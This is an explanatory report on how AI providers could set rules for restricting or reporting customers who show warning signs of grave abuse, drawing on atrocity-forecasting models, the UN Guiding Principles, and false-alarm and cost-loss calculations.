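# How AI providers can set rules for acting on warning signs of customer abuse

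## What does it mean to act on a warning about a customer?

Companies that develop or host AI models sell access to individuals, firms, police forces and armies, and they sometimes find signs that a customer may do grave harm. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user after an automated system and then human reviewers had examined the account, but it did not tell the police. OpenAI later explained that it had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required. More than seven months after the ban, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Global News reported.

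OpenAI says it has since made its test for police referrals more flexible. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that the company's global affairs team rejected recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If its denial is true, either its threshold was too high for this case or it had too little evidence. The threshold would hardly have mattered if executives set aside the advice, as the plaintiffs allege.

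A provider that receives a warning about a customer may have to decide whether to act before it can know if the warning is right. People may die if it waits, but acting may mean giving an innocent person's private conversations to the police or taking a service away from people who depend on it. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the company switched both off for every customer (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). One commentator in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that blunt restrictions can slow the repair of security holes and "push workarounds into less transparent channels". The suspension had nothing to do with abuse by customers, but a suspension over abuse could have the same side effects.

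A provider can decide each case as it arises, or it can set triggers in advance, which are conditions that require it to take a specified step. The steps available to it depend first on how it sold the access.

### What a provider can see and switch off

In a hosted service, the model runs on the provider's own computers, and every request passes through them. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) notes that the provider may hold prompts, conversation histories and its own inferences about the user. It has these records only if it chose to keep them, and they help to identify someone only if it stored them in a form it can link to a person. The provider can close one account, block one function or shut down a whole model, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

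Many firms and public bodies instead use a model through a private cloud, where a cloud company runs the model inside its own boundary, under the customer's account. Two providers then share the work, and the one that built the model may see none of the prompts or outputs. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Claude models this way through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic receives none of the content. AWS keeps nothing for the older Claude Opus 4.8. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that some customers have an exemption even for the newer models until the end of 2026. These terms can change within months. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing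 Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let their prompts go to Anthropic, an arrangement that AWS now labels "legacy" and no longer carries out.

An air-gapped copy runs on the customer's premises with no link to the outside. Google sells a version of its cloud that the customer hosts, controls and manages. The equipment can run Google's AI models, and a Google datasheet describes it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Classified military networks pose a similar difficulty. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it could not see its models and had no "kill switch" for them once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a motive to stress this, because it was contesting the government's attempt to label it a supply chain risk, as Newsday reported. But Microsoft (2025), which had no stake in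 that lawsuit, also states that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers.

A reseller buys access and sells it on, often inside its own product, so the provider may know who the reseller is but not who the end user is. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the rules of 30 developers and found little evidence that the cloud companies and platforms distributing other firms' models had built tools to enforce those firms' rules. AWS's reviews show that this has changed for at least one distributor. Corporate structure can also hide a buyer. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, whose parent companies the Pentagon accuses of military ties. The sales broke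 no US law, but they show that a restriction on a country fails if it considers only where the buyer's office is.

With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download and run it. The developer then has few ways to monitor its use and no way to switch it off. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but such licences rest on copyright, and Klyman points out that copyright may not cover model weights. He expects most companies to comply anyway out of legal caution, but a government that intends to persecute people has less reason to fear a copyright suit.

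Armies and intelligence services are the customers most capable of mass violence, and they are also likely to want disconnected copies. So a provider's most important decision about them comes before delivery.

### Warnings about countries and warnings about customers

A country warning is about the risk that mass atrocities will begin in a particular country. The gravest form is mass killing, which the Early Warning Project, a forecasting effort that ranks countries by risk, defines as the deliberate killing of at least 1,000 noncombatants within a year because of their group identity. *How Companies Can Help Prevent Mass Atrocities* (Creedon, 2026) lists signs that a company can follow: hostile rhetoric or discriminatory laws against minorities, internet shutdowns, spyware aimed at human rights defenders, and changes in how security forces use violence. Much of this evidence is public,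 so a provider can gather it even if it can't see how customers use its models. But national risk is the same for every customer in a country, so it doesn't help a provider distinguish a children's hospital from a secret police force in the same capital.

A customer warning concerns what one buyer is doing. It may come from flagged prompts, as with the Tumbler Ridge account or the surveillance cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. It may also come from journalists, as when reporting on an Israeli military unit led to an inquiry at Microsoft. That inquiry used the company's business records and never opened the customer's content, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*. Such evidence is much harder to get, but it can justify restricting one customer without restricting others.

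Warnings about a country and warnings about a customer are more useful together. An interior ministry's request that a model match faces against a register of residents may be routine in one country but alarming in another where officials have begun to call a minority vermin. A provider can use rising national risk to decide where to look harder and which new contracts to question. That risk alone is a poor reason to cut off everyone in a country, partly because doing so would also cut off the local human rights defenders whom Creedon regards as a source of early warnings that company audits miss.

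### The response ladder

An AI provider can take several steps short of ending a customer's contract. A response ladder orders these steps from mild and reversible to severe, and sets a trigger for each.

| Step | What the provider does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Keeps and reviews more of the customer's traffic | Intrudes on privacy; impossible on an air-gapped copy |
| Questions to the customer | Asks for an account of how it uses the model | The customer may lie, and now knows of the suspicion |
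| Feature limits | Blocks certain functions or caps the number of requests | Requires control over the running model |
| Pause on new sales | Refuses new contracts, extra capacity or upgrades | Leaves existing use untouched |
| Suspension | Stops the service while it investigates | Interrupts legitimate work as well |
| Termination | Ends the contract | Gives up influence over the customer and any view of its conduct |
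| Notice | Tells likely victims or the authorities | The provider cannot take it back |

Parts of such a ladder already exist. On Bedrock, automated systems look for abuse first, and people may then review what they find for some models. AWS may then email the customer with questions, and may suspend a customer that breaks the terms or does not answer. China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which Klyman cites, require providers to act against illegal use by issuing warnings, limiting functions, and suspending or ending the service. OpenAI's reviewers report a conversation to the police if they find "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

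Notifying people outside the company is hard to place in the order of responses, because it doesn't always accompany closing an account. OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge user's account without notifying the police, and a provider could also warn the police but leave an account open to keep watching it. When the customer is a state, the authorities a provider would normally notify may be the ones committing the abuse. The provider could then notify only the victims, a court or another government.

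A provider also needs a contract term that justifies acting. All 30 policies in Klyman's survey forbade content that breaks the law, but only seven named surveillance as a prohibited category and only seven named weapons. A ban on illegal use is little help against a government that persecutes people under its own laws.

### False alarms and misses

No warning rule will be right every time. The table below uses invented figures for a provider with 1,000 government customers, ten of which will commit grave abuses within the year. The provider's rule flags 58 customers.

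| | Grave abuse follows | No grave abuse follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 8 correct alarms | 50 false alarms |
| **No alarm** | 2 misses | 940 correctly left alone |

The base rate is how often the abuse occurs in the whole group, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. A false alarm is a warning that isn't followed by abuse. A miss is abuse that occurs without a warning. Precision is the share of warnings that prove right, here 8 out of 58, or about 14%.

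This rule catches eight in ten abusers and wrongly flags only about one in twenty innocent customers. Most of the customers it flags are still innocent, because innocent customers far outnumber abusers. If abuse were ten times rarer and these rates stayed the same, the share of flagged customers who are abusers would drop to about 1.6%.

Whether 14% is high enough to act on depends on what the provider plans to do. The action threshold is the probability of harm above which a restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and each step on the ladder has its own threshold. A 14% chance of grave abuse is ample reason to ask a customer some questions, but a much weaker reason to end a contract with a health ministry.

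Real cases do not always fit into one cell. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI judged the alarm strong enough for a ban but too weak for a call to the police, so the same event was a correct alarm for the ban and a miss for the police call. And if a suspension prevents an atrocity, the record shows an alarm with no atrocity after it, just as it would for a false alarm.

### What the UN Guiding Principles ask

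The best-known standard for a company whose customers harm people is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Shift's *About This Interactive Version* records that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011. They set out what a company should do depending on how closely it is involved in the harm, but they are not a treaty and create no legal duties of their own.

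A company may cause an abuse, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through a business relationship. An AI provider that leaked the names of dissidents among its own users would cause the abuse. If its engineers adapted a model so that a police force could sort detainees by ethnicity, it would contribute to the abuse. If the police bought the ordinary service and did the sorting without the provider's help, the provider would probably be only directly linked, though people will dispute where a direct link ends and contribution begins.

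Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company that causes harm should stop. A company that contributes to harm should end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains. Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. Both companies should also help provide a remedy, but the Principles do not require this of a company that is only directly linked to the harm through a business relationship. The right action for that company depends on its leverage, how severe the abuse is, how crucial the relationship is to its business, and whether ending the relationship would itself harm people.

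A company that has leverage over an abusive customer should use it, and one that doesn't should try to gain some, for instance by offering incentives or acting with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account credible assessments of the damage its exit could do. The more severe the abuse, the faster it needs to see change. If it stays while the abuse continues, it should be able to show what it is doing about it and accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences. An AI provider's leverage depends largely on how the customer gets access to the model. A provider that hosts the model can threaten to switch it off, while one that has delivered an air-gapped copy has already given up most of its leverage.

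A warning can also change a provider's legal risk. According to the commentary to the Principles, the usual international standard for aiding and abetting a crime is "knowingly providing practical assistance or encouragement" that has a substantial effect on the crime. A provider that receives credible evidence and changes nothing will find it harder to claim that it did not know.

Under the Principles, companies should reassess risks when social tensions rise, but the Principles set no probability threshold for acting and no deadline. Later guidance has not filled this gap for AI developers, since a UN working group's report (United Nations, 2025) deals with the states and businesses that buy and deploy AI. Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, argues that limits on government use of AI now rest on separate deals between companies and states, with no common framework or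 independent verification.

Creedon urges companies to decide what would trigger suspension or withdrawal before a conflict breaks out. Her main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when many companies had no plan and left Russia late, inconsistently and at great cost. No AI provider is publicly known to tie access to an atrocity forecast, though one could have such a rule without publishing it. Providers' known restrictions are based on a user's conduct, a buyer's location or a government's order.

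## How well can mass killing be forecast?

After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the Clinton administration wanted earlier warning of future genocides. In 1998, the CIA asked the political scientist Barbara Harff to find out which national crises end in mass murder, and her work produced one of the earliest statistical models of genocide risk. She drew on the data and methods of the State Failure Task Force, a research group that senior US policymakers had requested in 1994 and that later became the Political Instability Task Force.

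Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust* (2003) covers 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or "politicide" followed in 35 of them. Politicide is Harff's term for a sustained attempt to destroy a group because of its political opposition. Harff sets no minimum number of deaths, so she counts the killing of about 900 Iranian Baha'is as genocide.

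Harff compared the 35 crises that led to genocide or politicide with the 91 that didn't, using conditions one year before the killing began. Autocracy raised the odds of such killing 3.5 times, and an earlier episode raised them 3.4 times. The odds were about 2.6 times higher if the ruling elite held an ideology that excluded some groups, if it came from an ethnic minority, or if the country traded little. Heavy political upheaval over the previous 15 years raised them 1.7 times.

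With these six factors, the model correctly classified 26 of the 35 crises that led to mass murder (74%) and 66 of the 91 that did not (73%). Its misses included Uganda in 1972, Chile in 1973 and Yugoslavia in 1992. But Harff tested the model on the same crises she used to build it, and a model usually does worse on new events. She also set the cutoff for predicting mass murder at a probability of 25% rather than 26% because that classified one more case correctly.

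Later forecasters covered more countries and changed what they predicted. *Genocide Forecasting* (Goldsmith and Butcher, 2017) assesses the Atrocity Forecasting Project, which keeps Harff's definition but ranks stable countries as well as unstable ones. The Early Warning Project has published its rankings since 2014. According to The Dartmouth's *Spotlight on The Early Warning Project* (2024), it is a joint effort of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, and the political scientist Benjamin Valentino had earlier built similar models for the US government.

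ViEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, forecasts political violence more broadly. Håvard Hegre, who leads it, describes its design in an essay in Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues' *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (2022). From 2018, ViEWS estimated whether at least 25 people would die in a country in a given month. Hegre's team then moved towards forecasting the number of deaths.

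| Forecast | What it predicts | Period | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harff's model | Genocide or politicide in a country already in crisis | One year ahead | Six political, ethnic and economic factors |
| Atrocity Forecasting Project | New genocide or politicide in any covered country | Five years | 19 predictors, including elections and wars in neighbouring states |
| Early Warning Project | A new mass killing within a country | Two calendar years | About 30 measures of politics, conflict, rights and living conditions |
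| ViEWS | Deaths from political violence, whether new or continuing | A series of coming months | Conflict records and other risk indicators |

### How the Early Warning Project builds its ranking

The project counts an event as a mass killing only if at least 1,000 members of a targeted group are killed within a year and the killers and victims live in the same country. It forecasts mass killing instead of genocide partly because there have been too few genocides for a statistical model to learn from (*Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide*).

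The Early Warning Project requires each variable to be public, regularly updated, available for nearly every country and traceable back to at least 1960, according to its *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024). It also avoids data that researchers may have coded differently because they knew a massacre had followed. Its *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* lists the variables it uses, including infant mortality, population, recent coup attempts, battle deaths, bans on political parties and killings by the state. The project leaves out hate speech because no dataset on it meets the criteria.

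The model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a country's value on one variable, and each b is that variable's weight. The project fits the weights to the history of mass killings since 1960. With 30 variables and so few events, the weights could easily reflect coincidences. The project therefore uses "elastic-net" regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights. Part of the penalty grows with the absolute size of each weight and can reduce a useless variable's weight to exactly zero. The other part grows with the square of each weight and keeps any weight from becoming extreme.

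The weights measure only correlation. For example, countries that have not accepted a particular UN protocol on civil and political rights have a higher estimated risk, but the project warns that persuading them to accept it might not prevent any mass killings. A provider should be similarly careful about treating a better score as proof that a government has become safer.

The project applies the fitted model to the latest data to estimate each country's risk over two calendar years. It used one-year forecasts at first. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19* (2018) explains that a longer window gives people more time to act and improves accuracy, because the exact start of a mass killing is hard to predict. The project then ranks the countries and treats the top 30 as high risk, according to its page *About the Statistical Risk Assessment*.

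Much of the two-year forecast period has passed by the time anyone sees the ranking. The Early Warning Project's *Summary Handout* (2025), which covers 2025–26, is dated 15 December 2025. A provider that read it that day had little more than a year of the forecast period left, and the forecast used data from 2024, so it didn't account for anything that had happened in 2025.

The project's website lets users make up for some of this delay by changing a variable. In the 2024–25 ranking, Bangladesh was 13th with a risk of 4.9%. If a user assumed that political killings there had become systematic and had top leaders' approval, the estimate rose to 8% and the country moved up to sixth.

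### The 2025–26 ranking

Burma leads the current ranking, followed by Chad, Sudan, India and Burkina Faso. Pakistan, Afghanistan, Nigeria, Yemen and Guinea complete the top ten. The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* reports that India's estimated risk of a new mass killing by the end of 2026 is 7.5%, the highest for any country without one already under way.

That is about one chance in 13, so by the model's estimate India is far more likely to have no new mass killing in the period than to have one. The top 30 also includes Indonesia, Russia, Turkey and China. Together the 30 countries have more than half of the world's people, so the list is a poor basis for a ban on sales.

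A rank and a probability can also give very different impressions. In the 2018–19 assessment, Côte d'Ivoire ranked 11th with a 9% risk and Cameroon 17th with 7.2%. India's 7.5% would have placed it between them. The same estimated risk would therefore have met a "top five" trigger in one assessment but not the other.

The model's ranking of countries is probably easier to trust than its exact percentages. The 2024–25 report gives the historical rate of new mass killings as 1.4% of countries a year, which would mean nearly five new episodes among 168 countries over two years. But the model's average two-year risk was 1.6%, which implies fewer than three. The report also gives a figure of one or two new episodes a year, which would fit the model better.

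### How accurate the forecasts have been

The Early Warning Project tested its model by building it on data from one set of years and comparing its forecasts with what happened in later years. About two-thirds of the countries that went on to have a new mass killing had ranked in the top 30 for risk. Thirty countries picked at random from the 168 would include fewer than one in five of them, so the model is clearly better than chance. But about a third of new mass killings still occurred outside this large high-risk group.

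The two-in-three figure comes from few events. If the test years had contained 15 new mass killings, ten of them in the top 30, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Jay Ulfelder, who helped lead the project at its public launch, acknowledged in The Monkey Cage's *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015) that there had been too few events to grade its performance.

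Burma is the clearest forecasting success. When the US Holocaust Memorial Museum released the 2016 assessment, it noted that Burma had been among the three highest-risk countries for three years running. The project dates the mass killing of Rohingya civilians from 2016. Lawrence Woocher, research director at the museum's genocide prevention centre, writes in Just Security's *Latest Atrocities Highlight the Importance of Early Warning* that Ethiopia also ranked consistently high before mass killing began there.

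The test also counts Burma's next mass killing as a hit, because the country was in the assessment's top 30. But Burma ranked only 17th before the February 2021 coup, after which the army began killing suspected opponents of the junta, according to a later report from the Early Warning Project. A provider that watched only the ten highest-ranked countries would have missed Burma.

Some countries stay near the top of the risk ranking for years without a new mass killing. By 2018, Turkey had been in the top 15 in three assessments and Yemen had ranked sixth or higher in all three, but neither had a new episode by the project's definition. This does not prove the estimates wrong, since most countries with a 10% risk should not have a new mass killing, but a provider would have faced the same warning for years.

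Rankings can also jump when little has changed in the country. South Sudan went from 86th to 18th between two assessments although its data had barely changed, and the project attributes the shift to minor changes in the model. Burkina Faso rose from 29th to sixth partly because the project had just recorded, five years late, a mass killing by Islamist militants that began in 2019. Records of past events are also used to grade these forecasts, and they can be delayed like this.

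Goldsmith and Butcher ran a rarer kind of test by checking a list that their project had published. The list named 15 of 142 countries as most at risk of genocide or politicide in 2011–15. They compared it with three records of what followed: UN warnings, alerts from the organisation Genocide Watch, and the Political Instability Task Force's list of events. Depending on the record, between a third and a half of the cases were in the 15 listed countries, and between 11 and 14 of the 15 were false alarms.

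They also report the area under the curve, which is the chance that a country where the event occurred had received a higher risk score than a country where it did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The reported values ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, but the highest is based on only two events, in the Central African Republic and Iraq. The forecast used data only up to 2010, but the project published it in August 2012, after the violence in Syria and Libya had begun.

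### What the forecasts leave out

The Early Warning Project does not forecast killing by foreign forces because, it says, it can forecast violence within countries more reliably. It therefore leaves out Russia's killing of civilians in Ukraine, the Saudi-led coalition's killings in Yemen and civilian deaths in the war between Israel and Hamas. This is a serious gap for an AI provider, because an army can use a model at home to choose targets abroad, and its country's rank would not reflect the risk to people there.

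The project also does not predict whether an existing mass killing will get worse. Akinwotu (2026), in *Conflicts around the globe hit highest levels since World War II*, reports that massacres in El Fasher, in Sudan's Darfur region, pushed one-sided violence in Africa to its highest level since the Rwandan genocide. The Early Warning Project had listed the Rapid Support Forces' attacks in Darfur as an ongoing mass killing since 2023, so Sudan's high rank referred to the risk of a separate mass killing, by a new perpetrator or against a new group of victims.

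ViEWS does cover escalation. PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute that helps to run it, reported that the projected death toll for Sudan in 2026 had more than doubled within a month. The forecast was still below the roughly 7,200 deaths recorded so far in 2025, and PRIO says that the system tends to underestimate deaths. Monthly updates are much more useful to a provider than an annual list, though a forecast that changes this fast is probably partly reacting to events already under way. ViEWS also forecasts the number of deaths rather than whether a government is about to attack a civilian group.

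The forecasts may barely reflect repression that stops short of mass killing. A police force that uses AI to track and detain a minority could do enormous harm without causing the 1,000 deaths that the model is built to predict. Venezuela ranked 81st in 2024–25, even though a UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that its government had committed crimes against humanity, including torture and enforced disappearances. The project also warns that its data may not reflect conditions in places where governments keep observers out, such as Xinjiang in China.

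Hegre objects to such cut-offs in general. A threshold of 1,000 deaths a year would have included the fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region in 2020 but excluded Mali and Burkina Faso, and he doubts that these conflicts were fundamentally different. He would rather forecast the probabilities of different death tolls, such as a 5% chance of more than 1,000 deaths and a 50% chance of more than 500. Users could then choose the level of violence that matters to them.

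The ranking also doesn't identify who is likely to kill, because the Early Warning Project gives each country one figure for governments and armed groups together. In Burkina Faso, militants carried out the mass killing that the project recorded, and they are unlikely to have a contract with an AI company. The country's army has also killed hundreds of civilians, so the government would be a risky customer, but a provider would have to learn that from other evidence.

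### Experts, crowds and language models

Clionadh Raleigh, who founded the conflict-data organisation ACLED, argues in her essay for the collection by Zapata and colleagues that global models are the wrong tool because conflicts grow out of local politics and follow no general formula. Knowing that Somalia will be violent tomorrow is little help. People working there need to know which armed groups are active, what they want and how they are likely to compete. A provider assessing a particular ministry or police unit needs the same sort of detail.

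Local experts can miss things too. Goldsmith and Butcher's model put the Central African Republic first on its list using data up to 2010, whereas the International Crisis Group, which relies on expert analysts, began to signal serious concern only after a coup in 2013. Goldsmith and Butcher picked this example after the fact, though, and the same list put Ecuador eighth. Experts may also have loyalties that affect their judgment. Victor Okorie, writing in the same collection as Raleigh, describes a British team that went to assess the killing of Igbo people during Nigeria's civil war, never left Lagos, and produced a report that suited the Nigerian government.

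Forecasting crowds combine many people's estimates, which can cancel out some individual errors. The Early Warning Project ran one alongside its model. The Forward's *Can New Number Crunchers Predict Upcoming Genocide* reported that area experts had put the chance of genocide in Burma within a year at slightly more than 50%, and credited them with foreseeing the killing in South Sudan and the Central African Republic. A crowd can revise its estimate the day after a coup, but its members can also be swayed by the same alarming news. We can learn little from a few famous successes about how often a crowd's 50% warnings come true.

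Language-based methods could fill one of the gaps in the statistical models, since they can search for threats and dehumanising speech that no annual dataset records. Quscondy Abdulshafi of Freedom House, in another of the essays, urges atrocity researchers to work with social media companies on this. He says the obstacles include the volume of posts and the difficulty of interpreting local dialects. Governments that incite violence online may also control access to the evidence.

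General-purpose language models are hard to test on past atrocities. A model trained on text from 2024 has been trained on accounts of the war in Tigray, so asking it to estimate Ethiopia's risk in 2020 partly tests recall. A fair test needs forecasts recorded before the events, and with only one or two new mass killings a year, a convincing record would take many years to build. Until then, such a model is better suited to finding and summarising evidence for human analysts than to supplying a probability that alone triggers a restriction.

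### Which countries belong in the comparison?

Mass killing looks extremely rare across all countries. Goldsmith and Butcher put new genocides and politicides at about 0.5% of country-years (one country observed for one year). Harff thought it pointless to compare Rwanda with France or Canada, so she looked only at countries already in crisis. In her data, 35 of 126 crises led to genocide or politicide, a base rate of 28%. The two figures are not directly comparable because a crisis can last for years, but the difference is still very large.

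How useful a warning appears depends on which countries are counted. Harff's model was right about 26 of the 51 crises it flagged. The same error rates applied to every country in the world would produce far more false alarms than correct warnings. Someone who wants providers to act earlier could reasonably argue that the worldwide base rate makes warnings look weaker than they are, because it includes stable countries such as Canada, where nobody was considering a restriction.

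A forecast limited to countries in crisis still depends on somebody predicting the crisis. If a stable country has a 4% chance of falling into civil war or regime collapse, and 28% of such crises lead to mass murder, its risk by that route is 4% × 28%, or about 1.1%. Narrowing the comparison only moves the uncertainty to an earlier step. A forecaster interviewed in Pacific Standard's *This Political Scientist Forecasted the Central African Republic Genocide* said his team therefore estimated the risk of instability first and used it as a predictor of genocide. He considered a model limited to unstable countries less useful.

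Measured results do not settle the dispute. Goldsmith and Butcher compared their worldwide lists with those that Harff and her colleague Ted Robert Gurr made for 2011, 2013 and 2015. The UN later issued warnings for about 18% of the entries on Goldsmith and Butcher's lists and 15% of those on Harff and Gurr's, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Goldsmith and Butcher's strongest argument for a worldwide model is that it can identify a country before others are worried about it, and their evidence for this is mainly the case of the Central African Republic.

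A provider can use both base rates, depending on the country's situation. For a country at peace, it should start from the low worldwide figure, even if analysts fear trouble. Once a civil war has begun or a regime has collapsed, the country belongs in Harff's group and the higher figure applies. Harff found that almost all genocides of the previous half-century occurred during or just after such upheavals, so a provider that waits for an upheaval would miss few cases. But it would have less time to act, and it may already have delivered an air-gapped copy that it cannot switch off.

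## How strong should a warning be before a provider acts?

Suppose a provider stopped selling to all 30 countries that the Early Warning Project ranks as high risk. In the project's tests, two-thirds of new mass killings began in the top 30 countries. If two began among the 168 ranked countries during the two-year forecast, about 1.3 of them would therefore be in the top 30. The provider's precision would be about 4%, meaning that about 29 of the 30 countries it cut off would have no new mass killing in that period.

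Two is only a guess, as the Early Warning Project's historical average and its model's average risk both imply more, while its record of recent years implies fewer. Its *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings through 2023* (2024) dates only four episodes to the seven years from 2017 to 2023. These are the killings by Islamist militants in Burkina Faso, by Ethiopia's government in Tigray, by Burma's army after the 2021 coup, and by the Rapid Support Forces in Darfur.

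| Basis for the estimate | New mass killings in two years | Of these, in the top 30 | Precision of cutting off all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 4.7 | 3.1 | 10% |
| The model's average risk | 2.7 | 1.8 | 6% |
| Episodes dated 2017–23 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3% |

The recent count may still rise. The project counts a mass killing only once it is large enough, but then dates it to the first year in which the group killed more than 100 civilians, which can be years earlier. Even at the highest of these rates, about 27 of the 30 countries would have no new mass killing.

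A shorter list would be only a little more precise. If the project's percentages are accurate, the expected share of listed countries that will have a new mass killing is the average of their risks. Landau's *How to Use The Early Warning Project's Statistical Risk Assessment* reports that Afghanistan, the highest-risk country in the 2023–24 assessment, had a 6.5% chance of one. A provider that cut off only Afghanistan would still have had about a 93% chance of being wrong.

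A fixed percentage threshold would also trigger action erratically. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2019–2020* listed seven countries with a risk above 10%. The 2023–24 assessment listed none, and the next year's listed four: Chad, Sudan, Burma and Pakistan.

Better forecasting would still leave many false alarms when the event is rare. Ulfelder (2011), in *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, imagines 150 countries, five of which fall into civil war each year. A model that correctly classifies 80% of the countries that will have a war and 80% of those that won't would flag 33 countries, only four of which would have a war. At 95% accuracy, which Ulfelder did not expect to see in his lifetime, the model would flag 12 countries, five of which would have a war. Raising the cutoff reduces the number of countries flagged, but the model then misses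 more wars.

Forecasters can improve precision by predicting more common events. Ulfelder suggested forecasting the start of smaller atrocities, such as the killing of more than 100 noncombatants in a year. This would give the model more past cases to learn from and might give a provider an earlier warning of a larger campaign.

A provider could be right to act in some of the cases this count treats as false alarms. At the end of 2023, the project listed eight governments with mass killings still under way. Six of those countries are in the current top 30: Burma, Ethiopia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Sudan and Syria. If a provider cut off Burma's army and no additional mass killing began there, that would count as a false alarm in the table above, though few people would call the decision wrong. The other two, North Korea and South Sudan, are outside the top 30. A provider therefore needs a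 separate rule, which doesn't require a forecast, for killings that have already begun.

### False alarms among customers

Abusers are usually much rarer among a provider's customers than mass killings are among high-risk countries, so false alarms are an even bigger problem. The figures below are for an imaginary provider with 1 million customers, 100 of whom are committing or preparing grave abuse. Its detection system flags 95% of the abusers and 1% of everyone else.

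| | Abusers | Other customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| **Not flagged** | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

The system wrongly flags only one innocent customer in 100, yet fewer than 1% of the customers it flags are abusers (95 out of 10,094). Ulfelder points out that drug tests, tests for rare diseases and polygraph screening for security clearances all have this problem.

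The provider could require stronger evidence before the system flags a customer. If the system then flagged 60% of abusers and 0.1% of everyone else, it would catch 60 abusers and wrongly flag 1,000 other customers. Precision would rise to about 6%, but the system would miss 40 abusers instead of five.

A second check can do much more if it brings in new evidence. Suppose human reviewers examine all 10,094 flagged accounts, confirm 95% of the abusers and wrongly confirm 1% of the others. They would confirm about 90 abusers and 100 innocent customers, a precision of 47%. At 15 minutes an account, the reviews would take about 2,500 hours, which a large provider could easily staff.

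This result depends on the reviewers making different mistakes from the system. The system may wrongly flag a novelist who asks for help with a scene about a massacre, and reviewers who see only the same text may make the same mistake. Reviewers who can also check business records, or ask the customer what it is doing, are less likely to do so.

### The cost-loss model

A warning with low precision can still be worth acting on. Weather forecasters have a simple method for deciding when to act, called the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to the early twentieth century.

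Imagine a road authority that can spread grit at a cost C. If it doesn't and the road freezes, accidents and delays cause a loss L. Gritting costs C whatever the weather. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, so its average cost is pL. The authority should grit when pL is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C/L

Studies that Richardson cites put this ratio at 12.5% for winter road gritting, 3% for drying raisins, and 2–5% for protecting orchards. An orchard owner with a ratio of 5% should protect the fruit even when the chance of damage is only slightly above 5%.

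A sensible policy can therefore produce many false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the model to Aesop's fable. They value an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and three lost sheep at $600, so the boy should call for help whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false. They also show that the best threshold can be higher if false alarms make people less willing to respond.

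In the basic model, protection always works. Richardson's general version counts only the part of the loss that action can prevent, and a provider needs this version because a customer that loses access may find another AI model. H is the harm if the abuse goes ahead with the provider's service still available, r is the share of that harm a restriction would prevent, and C is the cost of the restriction, including the cost to legitimate users.

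Without the restriction, the expected harm is pH. With it, the expected total is C + p(1 − r)H, because the provider imposes the cost for certain and some of the harm may still happen. The restriction is the better choice when

C + p(1 − r)H < pH

Subtracting p(1 − r)H from both sides leaves C < prH, so the action threshold is

p > C/(rH)

Suppose the harm is 100 times as bad as the restriction, so that C = 1 and H = 100. If the restriction would prevent half the harm (r = 0.5), the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. If it would prevent only 5% of the harm (r = 0.05), the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. At r = 0.01, the threshold reaches 100%, and the restriction never does more good than harm.

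The same warning can justify restricting a customer that relies on a provider's hosted model but not one that could quickly switch to an open-weight model. A provider setting a threshold therefore has to estimate r, which is easy to forget when the possible harm is horrifying.

This formula counts the burden of a restriction, C, equally whether or not the customer is an abuser. A provider might instead count it only for innocent customers, which changes the threshold to C/(C + rH). With the same numbers, this gives 2% and 17% instead of 2% and 20%, so the choice makes little difference when the threshold is low.

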